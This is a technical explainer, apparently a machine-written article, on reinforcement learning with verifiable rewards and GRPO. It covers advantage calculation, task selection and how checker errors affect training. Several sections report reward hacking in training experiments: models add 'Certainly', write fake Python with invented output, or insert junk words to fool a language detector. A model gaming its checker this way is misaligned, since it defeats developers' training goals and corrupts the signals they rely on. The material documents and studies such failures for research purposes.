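# Restricting reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check: SQL, code, schema validation and instruction constraints

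## How a model is trained on answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using a program that decides whether each of its answers is right. It comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). RLVR itself doesn't need example answers. Developers supply tasks and a checker, a program that passes or fails an answer by fixed rules, for instance by running code against a set of tests. The model writes several answers to each task, the checker marks them, and an algorithm, usually group relative policy optimization (GRPO), adjusts the model to make answers like the ones that passed more likely.

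Practitioners' guides commonly recommend the method for database queries, program code, structured data and countable instructions. For creative writing and other matters of taste, they recommend rewards that come from people's preferences or from written criteria. This advice is easy to misread as a requirement of GRPO. Following one question through one training step shows what GRPO does and does not require.

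### One question, eight queries

Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, trained models to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases, over tables of athletes, tournaments and medals. One of their questions is "How many years passed between Simon Fairweather's first and most recent International medal?" The right answer is 9.

The policy, or the model being trained, receives the question and a description of the tables. It samples several complete answers, called rollouts, say eight. Because sampling involves chance, the eight queries differ. Two find the years of Fairweather's earliest and latest medals and subtract one from the other. Three search for a tournament called "International", which does not exist in the database, and return nothing. Two crash because they contain a misspelt column name, and one counts medals instead of years. The checker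 runs all eight on the database and compares each result with the reference answer, 9, which the developers stored beforehand. The two that match get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The reward depends only on the result, not on the SQL itself, because Kulkarni and Srikumar assume that a query with the right result is correct.

GRPO now turns the rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage tells how far its reward lies above or below the average of its own group. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a mathematics model:

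$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With two passes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing query gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing query gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero.

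With pass-or-fail rewards, everything depends on the share of the group that passes. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes this share as $p$ and shows that a pass receives √((1−p)/p) and a failure −√(p/(1−p)). For a group of eight that gives:

| Passes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
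| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

A lone success on a hard question and a lone failure on an easy one therefore both count heavily. Part of this effect comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which some versions of the algorithm don't do. Dr. GRPO, a variant described in Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, omits this step. With Dr. GRPO, the two groups of queries above would receive +0.75 and −0.25.

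The last part of the step changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout, the algorithm divides the probability the updated policy gives it by the probability it had when the policy wrote the rollout. It multiplies that ratio by the rollout's advantage, averages the results over the tokens and the group, and moves the weights in the direction that raises this average. This makes tokens in passing queries more probable and tokens in failing queries less probable. Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, the method assigns credit crudely. A clumsy but harmless join in a passing query gets as much credit as the subtraction that made the query right.

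One of two limits on the update is a clip on the ratio, controlled by a setting ε. When the advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the ratio passes 1 + ε, and when the advantage is negative, it stops growing once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. For example, with ε at 0.2, if a token in a passing query had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. The clip matters when developers make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The *DeepSeekMath* run made a single update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 at that update and the clip had no effect.

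The other device is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It lowers the objective by an amount that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this training. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates this amount as x − log x − 1, where x is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The penalty is used because a policy trained to improve only what a checker measures can get worse at other things. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open training recipe, found that as the penalty shrank, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score over all evaluations typically dropped. But *Reasoning Curriculum*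 (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

### Where the parts came from

GRPO was introduced to reduce the computing resources needed for training. The established algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's own size, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* replaced that estimate with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. This requires sampling many answers per question, and its own run sampled 64 for each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. The rewards in that run came from a learned reward model, a neural network that outputs a score, rather than directly from a checker, although that network's training data came from rules about answer correctness.

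*Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) later in 2024. It kept PPO rather than using GRPO, and replaced the learned reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were 7,473 school mathematics problems, 7,500 competition problems and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can test.

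*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined the two and made the approach widely known. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned only from rule-based rewards. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

GRPO was first used with a learned reward, and RLVR with an algorithm other than GRPO. A later stage of DeepSeek-R1's training also ran GRPO on general prompts, with scores from learned preference models. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) states formally that GRPO admits any scalar reward. The advantage formula needs one number per rollout, which can be a test result, a preference score or a mark from an LLM judge (a language model that grades answers). Tutorials blur the distinction between GRPO and RLVR. Red Hat (2026), for example, introduces them as the same technique in a guide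 to its own training tools. Cloud documentation is clearer, perhaps because customers have to fill in the settings. AWS's *RFT*, which documents Amazon's reinforcement fine-tuning service, describes one variant with a code-based reward and another with an LLM judge. Both use the same training parameters, except that the LLM-judge variant has a template for the judge instead of the preset reward function.

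Papers also use the word "verifiable" inconsistently. Gupta and Joshi count language models that compare an answer with a reference among the verifiers of RLVR. In the narrower sense, only a program with fixed rules qualifies. Restricting training to verifiable tasks rules out some tasks only in this narrower sense, because an LLM judge will score any answer.

### A checker and a learned reward model

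Before RLVR, this kind of training generally used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people choose. They then train the policy on the reward model's score, which is called a preference reward.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes how its developers built a reward model for helpfulness using judgments from a language model instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order so that neither position had an advantage. The developers averaged the four judgments and kept only the pairs with a clear gap between the answers. They also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, because a reward model can otherwise learn to score length instead of quality. The final dataset had 66,000 pairs.

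A reward model of this kind is useful because it can score a short story as readily as a query. But it extrapolates its scores from pairs that somebody judged earlier, and the policy's answers look less like those pairs as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* raised this problem and tried retraining the reward model on fresh rollouts mixed with 10% of the older data. The database check doesn't need to be updated, because a query that returns 9 passes regardless of how strong the policy that wrote it is.

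A checker can still pass a wrong answer (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). A policy may also learn to get reward without doing the intended task any better, which is called reward hacking. But a developer can read the checker's rules and find the fault in them, whereas a reward model's standards are spread across billions of weights.

### The rule for choosing tasks

According to Red Hat, GRPO suits any task for which a developer can write a function that checks the answer, such as SQL that returns the expected rows, code that passes its tests, and JSON or XML that fits a schema. NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* includes a decision table that recommends RLVR with GRPO for problems where an algorithm can verify success, and RLHF for problems of nuanced human preference. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* also calls for clear tasks with verifiable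 answers. Promptfoo, a software vendor, says in its blog post *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Makes Models Faster, Not Smarter* that RLVR fails for creative writing and brand voice.

There is little evidence for the advice to restrict reinforcement learning to tasks that a program can check. Red Hat's demonstration raised accuracy at calling software tools from 33% to 67%, but it used only three test prompts, so a single prompt changed from fail to pass. Red Hat, NVIDIA and AWS do not compare the method's results on checkable and uncheckable tasks. The advice therefore has to be judged on its reasoning, which is easiest to do with particular tasks.

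The medal question is an example for SQL. For code, the task might be to write a function that returns the median of a list. The checker runs the function on two lists and checks that it returns 2 for [3, 1, 2] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. A function fails if it doesn't sort its input, or if it returns one of the two middle values for the second list.

Schema validation is a weaker check because it tests the structure of an answer, not whether the answer is right. A schema lists the fields that a piece of structured data must contain and the type of each. In an example from OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service that OpenAI is now winding down, a model answers security questionnaires with a JSON object of exactly two text fields, "compliant" and "explanation". A validator rejects an answer that lacks a field, adds a third, or puts a number where text belongs, but it accepts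 any text in the "compliant" field, even if it is wrong. OpenAI therefore bases half the reward on comparing the "compliant" field with a stored value, and half on a second language model's score for the explanation.

A program can check whether prose meets an instruction constraint, much as it can check data against a schema. If a user asks for a reply in exactly three paragraphs that uses the word "harbour" at least twice, a few lines of code can count the paragraphs and the occurrences of the word. *Tulu 3* uses a separate checking function for each type of constraint in its training set.

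A user might instead ask for a short story about a lighthouse keeper, under 500 words, with "harbour" in it twice. The same few lines of code can check the length and the word, but not whether the story is any good, and it is hard to see what further code could. There is no reference story to compare with, since two excellent stories may not have a sentence in common. A developer could measure variety of vocabulary or search for stock phrases, but a dull story can do well on every such measure. To identify tasks with this problem, OpenAI suggests asking whether qualified experts, working independently from the same instructions, would arrive at the same answer. They would on the medal question but not on the story, where different answers are desirable.

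### What the rule takes for granted

The checkable tasks share more than a function that returns pass or fail, and a task can meet Red Hat's wording of the rule and still be a poor candidate for reinforcement learning.

Each check has to take little time and compute. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts in each, which comes to about 5.3 million answers, too many for people to mark. The check must also be repeatable. If a query runs against a live database whose contents change during training, the same answer can pass at one time and fail at another, so its advantage depends partly on when it was checked.

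Somebody must also supply the reference answer or the specification. Red Hat advertises GRPO as requiring no human labelling, but that applies more to the rollouts than to the tasks. Kulkarni and Srikumar could train on 2,961 questions with known answers because their dataset's creators had generated each question from a template, together with a query that produced its answer. A company that has only a database and a list of its customers' questions doesn't start with known answers.

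The check also has to capture what the developer wants. The answer to the medal question is a small whole number, so a query with the wrong logic could return 9 by coincidence. For this reason, OpenAI advises making tasks guess-proof, for instance by replacing multiple choice with open answers. Probably the most useful advice in any of these guides is NVIDIA's recommendation to run the reward function on 50 to 100 of the model's outputs before any training and compare the scores with one's own judgment, which takes an afternoon.

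Finally, the policy must solve the task on some attempts but not all. This requirement follows from how GRPO calculates advantages, and it rules out more prompts than one might expect.

### Groups with no learning signal

If all eight queries fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula then divides zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* notes that standard implementations set every advantage to zero in this case. The policy therefore learns nothing from the checker's results. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a prompt with no correct rollouts also contributes no gradient under three algorithms related to GRPO.

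*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolates the effect in an experiment on 190 problems from the MATH benchmark. On each problem, a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had either passed all 512 of its attempts or failed all 512. During training on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the update, so training mainly kept the policy near its starting point. Without the KL penalty, a group of attempts that all pass or all fail contributes nothing to the update.

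How often a group gives no signal depends on the pass rate and the size of the group. If the policy solves a question with probability p, and its rollouts are independent, a group of G rollouts gives no signal with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. At a pass rate of 25%, this happens to a group of eight about one time in ten. At 5%, it happens about two times in three, and a group of 64 is needed to reduce that to about 4%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible gradient grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which peaks when half the rollouts pass. The theorem bounds the size of the update, but whether the update improves the policy depends partly on the checker.

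Much recent work on GRPO tries to avoid wasting computation on empty groups, in which the answers are all right or all wrong. DAPO, a widely used variant, detects these groups and samples again, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026). *Reasoning Curriculum* trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRESO, which uses a prompt's past rewards to predict whether it will be uninformative and, if so, skips it before sampling. These methods save computation, but they don't enable a model to learn from a question it never answers correctly. OpenAI's guide states categorically that a model with a 0% success rate cannot bootstrap its way up. NVIDIA recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning when the model rarely produces the right format, and switching to GRPO once it sometimes succeeds. The share of empty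 groups also varies widely between tasks in a mixed training run, according to work that *EP-GRPO* cites, so a model that trains on SQL, code and schemas together may learn far more from some than from others.

Another solution is to give partial credit. Kulkarni and Srikumar thought a pass-or-fail reward too sparse for SQL. They took off 100 points for a query that crashed, and gave 1 point for a query that ran, up to 100 more for overlap with the right rows, and a further 1,000 for an exact match. Eight failed queries can then receive different rewards, so the group produces a signal. But their groups contained only two queries, and in a group of two the formula turns any pair of unequal rewards into +1 and −1. The division removes the size of the gap, including the 1,000-point bonus, and keeps only which query did better. A query that runs but returns the wrong number, paired with one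 that crashes, gets the same +1 as a perfect query paired with a poor one.

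## Theory: what a pass-or-fail reward teaches when the checker errs

Mroueh proves that, for pass-or-fail rewards and under some simplifying assumptions, GRPO produces a policy that passes more often than the model it started from. A single update makes the passing rollouts in a group more probable, but that alone doesn't guarantee the result, because each update changes the next groups and the KL penalty pulls the policy back. Whether passing more often also means being correct more often depends on the checker.

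### Why the pass rate rises

Mroueh leaves out the clip and assumes that each update finds the best possible policy for its objective. For a single prompt, the objective is the weighted probability of passing answers, minus the weighted probability of failing answers, minus the KL penalty multiplied by a strength β. The weights are the sizes of the advantages for passing and failing answers, as in the earlier table, with p as the pass rate of the previous policy. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because it favors raising the probability of one set of samples and lowering that of another.

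The best policy for this objective has a simple form. Take the starting model's probability for every answer, multiply all the passing answers by one factor and all the failing answers by a smaller one, and rescale so that the total is 1. If the starting model passes with probability $p_0$, the pass rate after update $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)}$$

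This formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the exponential were 1, the right-hand side would equal $p_0$. The exponential is always less than 1, which makes the denominator smaller and $p_n$ larger than $p_0$.

For example, if a model starts with a pass rate of 20% and β is 1, the formula gives a pass rate of 75% after the first update, which settles near 68% with further updates. With β at 2, the pass rate settles near 41%, because a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The guarantee is relative to the starting model, so the pass rate can still fall from one update to the next, as it does here from 75%. Under some settings the pass rate never settles, and a model with an initial pass rate of zero never improves.

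Mroueh checked the theory by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model's average success rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. He also followed a few problems individually. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some, oscillated on others, and hardly moved on those where it began at zero.

In the proof, p is the probability of getting a reward, and the reward can be any rule that sorts answers into two groups, whether or not it tracks correctness. If a checker passed every answer containing the word "therefore", the theorem would guarantee more answers with "therefore" in them. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives. So the theorem is useful to a developer who wants correct answers only to the extent that the checker passes correct answers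 and rejects wrong ones.

### How errors shrink the signal

Two rates describe that match. The false-positive rate, written $a$ here, is the share of wrong answers that the checker rewards. The false-negative rate, $b$, is the share of right answers that it rejects. Subtracting both from 1 gives a single number:

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is the share of right answers that get a reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. A perfect checker has a J of 1. A coin toss and a checker that passes everything both have a J of 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than right ones.

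J also measures how much of the training signal survives the errors. Suppose that a share $c$ of the policy's answers is right. A right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the average reward over all answers is

$$c(1-b) + (1-c)a = a + cJ$$

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward. What remains, on average, is

$$\text{right answer: } (1-b) - (a + cJ) = J(1-c)$$

$$\text{wrong answer: } a - (a + cJ) = -Jc$$

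A perfect checker would have given $1-c$ and $-c$. The errors have multiplied both by J and done nothing else.

Take a policy that is right 20% of the time and a checker with 30% false positives and 5% false negatives, which makes J 0.65. Out of 100 answers, one would expect:

| | Rewarded | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 56 | 80 |

Of the 43 rewarded answers, 24 (about 56%) are wrong. The update still favours right answers, because the average reward is 0.43, and right answers score 0.52 above that on average while wrong answers score 0.13 below. It favours them 65% as strongly as it would with a perfect checker. If the error rates stay the same and the policy climbs to 80% right, only about 7% of the rewarded answers will be wrong.

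The factor J is exact only before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In this example, the checker's errors raise the standard deviation from 0.40 to about 0.50, so after the division the gap between right and wrong answers is roughly half what a perfect checker would produce.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, followed this signal through a whole training run. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a handful of approaches, some right and some wrong, and let GRPO move probability between them. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong approach, the share of wrong answers $w$ changes as

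$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. A small positive J slows the process down, with a J of 0.5 requiring about twice as many steps. Hence the paper's title: noise changes the rate of learning but not its fate.

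Rad and colleagues qualify that slogan themselves. With a KL penalty, the policy stops changing where the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward the reference model. A noisier checker weakens the reward's pull, so the policy stops closer to the reference model, and further training won't close the gap the noise causes.

### Experiments with random errors

All of this assumes that the checker errs at random, with a probability that depends only on whether the answer is right. Rad and colleagues tested the theory under that condition. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems in groups of eight, without a KL penalty, and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. The starting model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. The table gives the accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

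| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The direction of change reverses where the theory predicts, and the gains shrink roughly in step with J. Training stopped after two passes through the data, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up. The collapse in the last row is surprisingly severe for a J so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that truncation contributed, because a failing policy may write longer answers, and those that hit the length limit score zero regardless of quality.

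Of the two runs with a J of 0.3, the one whose checker makes only false negatives also does better. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict faster convergence when there are no false negatives, which would favour the other checker. The standard deviation of the rewards is a more likely reason. At 12.8% accuracy, the strict checker (false negatives only) rewards about 4% of answers and the lenient one about 74%, which gives standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.44. Dividing by the smaller number gives the same J a larger effect. Groups of eight reduce this advantage, since most would contain no passes under the strict checker, but they don't remove it. The calculation is rough because it treats all problems as equally hard.

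Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, got a more encouraging result. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, each with three tests. They selected groups of rollouts at random, with a set probability, and inverted every test result in those groups. Without noise, the average score late in training was 0.890. The score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups inverted, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The data don't fully support the title, because there were only 90 validation problems and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

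Inverting a whole group is also a mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if this happens with probability $p$, the expected update is $1-2p$ times the clean one. This factor is J again, since both error rates equal $p$. At 20% noise, 60% of the signal is left, and the order of the rollouts within each group is either intact or reversed. Flipping individual rollouts scrambles that order. At 10% noise, J is 0.8 for both methods, but the final score was 0.883 with whole groups inverted and 0.863 with single rollouts flipped. The second figure comes from only two runs, but it suggests that the effect of noise depends on more than J, even when errors are random. Plesner and colleagues also kept noise out of one part of the reward, the penalty for answers without a code block.

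Other models tolerate fewer wrong rewards. Gupta and Joshi summarize experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on the MATH-500 benchmark when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 76% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

A developer who knows the checker's error rates can try to correct for the noise. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive two corrections. The first replaces each reward $r$ with $(r-a)/J$. For the checker in the example above, a pass becomes +1.08 and a failure −0.46, which average exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO would cancel this correction, because it subtracts the mean of each group's rewards and divides by their standard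 deviation, so Cai and colleagues have to insert the corrected values after that step.

Their second correction needs only the false-negative rate, $b$. It weights a passing answer by $b$ and a failing one by $b-1$, here +0.05 and −0.95. The average weight is then zero for right answers and −0.65 for wrong ones, so the policy learns only by moving away from wrong answers. To estimate $b$ during training, they send a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model and count how many it accepts.

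Gupta and Joshi report that this second method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the checker rejected right answers in certain formats. With the errors of real checkers, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points. They also report that uncorrected noise hurt performance outside the training task. It lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%.

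### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or answer other than correctness. For example, a checker may reject right answers in an unusual format, or pass any answer that contains a certain phrase. The policy can learn to produce that phrase, and the false-positive rate then rises during training instead of staying fixed, which lowers J.

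Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a checker for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is always known. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, the GRPO variant that discards empty groups. At the training temperature, the starting models solved 20.6% (Qwen3-1.7B) and 16.2% (OLMo3-7B) of the sums. After training, their accuracy on new sums was:

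| Error built into the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: passes half of the wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects half of the right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
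| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little harm here, because the models could avoid them. When the checker rejected answers with the formula mark, the models stopped using the mark and still learned arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that rejected every answer in English. Its false-negative rate was close to 100% at the start, yet both models improved. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that made the language detector err.

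False positives, by contrast, stopped learning under one rule and made answers worse under another. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models put the word in front of mostly correct working. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer passed, which left no signal to learn from. Under the "python" rule, including the word led the models to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. This habit produces wrong answers, and training strengthened it until almost no answers were right.

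Egashira and colleagues separate these cases by defining the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect checker would have given the answers containing it. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The phrase "to the result" had a conditional advantage of +0.27 and occurred in 12% of the starting model's answers, and accuracy in that run levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but had a value of −0.13, and the model ended up repeating its instructions endlessly and got 2% of answers right. "Let me verify" had a similar negative value but occurred in only 6% of answers. It faded away during training, and accuracy reached 89%.

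A trigger that the policy never produces does no harm either. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

None of this is visible in an error rate measured before training. Egashira and colleagues found complete collapse with a checker whose initial false-positive rate was very low, which means a J close to 1. They also halved the range of accepted near misses, keeping only those on one side of the right number. The new checker made strictly fewer errors but trained worse models, probably because it pushed them to overestimate or underestimate.

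As a remedy, they also tested using a perfect checker on some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to rescue the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse required it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

### Why two opposite conclusions can both be right

The findings that "an imperfect verifier is good enough" and that "verification errors cause collapse" are compatible because they concern different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at random every time a question came up, so the policy had no pattern to learn. With J above zero, right answers still earned more reward on average than wrong ones. Egashira and colleagues' worst checkers made the same error every time a certain word appeared. When they made the "python" rule apply only half of the time, the policy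 no longer exploited it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

In a middle case, the checker's errors are systematic, but no general trick earns the reward. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced, so the same question always had the same wrong key. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks ended 1.5 points below a clean run with 10% of the answers replaced and 9.8 points below with all of them replaced. About 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in that study turned out to be right, so even the 9.8-point gap doesn't show the effect of a completely wrong answer key.

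Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of the conflicting studies in this way, and the experiments above support them. But the distinction between slower learning and lasting damage is less sharp in practice than in the theory. In the table above, OLMo lost 13.5 points to purely random false negatives. Real training runs have fixed budgets, so slower learning can reduce final performance as much as a lower ceiling does.

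### Improvement under random rewards

A rise in accuracy, which has so far counted as evidence that the policy learned from the checker's signal, can occur without such a signal. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had no connection to its answers. J is zero for such a reward, so the policy should only drift. Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy on MATH-500 nevertheless rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

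Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clip, which limits how much the probability of a rare token can rise. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.90 has a cap of 1.08, which it can never reach. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, and this model tends to reason in a code-like style that works well on mathematics.

Later studies dispute this. One attributes the gains to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another study calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. It also finds gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting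 model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clip settings.

A gain can be attributed to the checker only if a run with random rewards doesn't produce a similar gain. Rad and colleagues' experiment includes such a control, the run with a J of 0. It gained 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 for the run with correct verdicts, so most of the 8.0-point gain probably came from the checker. Mroueh reports a rise from 21% to 37.5% but has no such control. A policy can also gain by learning to finish its answers within the length limit or to put them in the expected format, and Plesner and colleagues say that they cannot fully separate such gains from better coding.

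### Injected errors and real ones

An experimenter who injects errors can measure J and the conditional advantage because they know whether each answer is correct. Developers use a checker because they don't know this. Even Rad and colleagues' noise-free runs relied on a finite set of tests, so the true J of their best checker was probably a little below 1.

Real errors also tend to recur on particular tasks. If the stored answer to the medal question were 8 instead of 9, every correct query would fail and any query that returned 8 would pass, each time the question came up. J is negative for that question, however high the average over the dataset. Flipping rewards at random spreads the same number of errors evenly and never produces such a question. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies the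 per-task errors that come with a test suite already in use.

Egashira and colleagues did model persistent errors, but they chose the triggers by hand, and the task was adding and subtracting decimals. They note that real checkers may have several faults that interact, and that the faults may depend on the question as well as the answer. Learning which triggers exist in a given test suite or LLM judge, and how easily a policy finds them, requires studying that checker. When Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a language model that predicted the test results, the policy's score depended heavily on which model they used. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.704, then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising.

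## Audits of fixed answers: how often checkers and judges are wrong

An audit can measure a real checker's errors without training a policy. Researchers collect answers they know to be right or wrong, run the checker or judge on them, and count the wrong answers it accepts and the right ones it rejects. To establish correctness, some researchers have people or a stronger model label the answers. Others rewrite a correct answer in ways that can't change its meaning, or run a program alongside a trusted one and compare the outputs.

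Error counts are easy to misread because audits divide them by different totals. In the theory above, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that are rejected. Many audits instead publish errors as a share of all answers, or precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right and a judge accepts all 1,000, its precision is 90%, but its false-positive rate is 100% because it accepted all 100 wrong answers.

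### Two graders on one benchmark

Cai and colleagues ran a rule-based checker and an LLM judge on the same 500 answers, which the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to the MATH-500 problems:

| Grader | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 | 52 |
| LLM judge | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) | 249 |

The percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so the error rates defined earlier are higher. For example, if 300 of the answers were right, the rule-based checker rejected 17% of them.

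An exact-match rule rejected a correct answer to a problem about the probability that exactly four of seven islands have treasure. The stored answer was 448/15625, and the model wrote the equivalent decimal, 0.028672. In another problem, the task was to find the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, which is −50. The judge accepted a response in which the model copied out a different sum, followed by a long row of empty answer boxes.

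The judge was wrong on almost exactly half of the answers, about as often as a coin toss would be. From these counts, its J can be at most about 0.04, whatever share of the answers was right. The judge was probably TinyV, the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that Cai and colleagues use elsewhere in the study, so the result is weak evidence about large judges.

### Answer matchers

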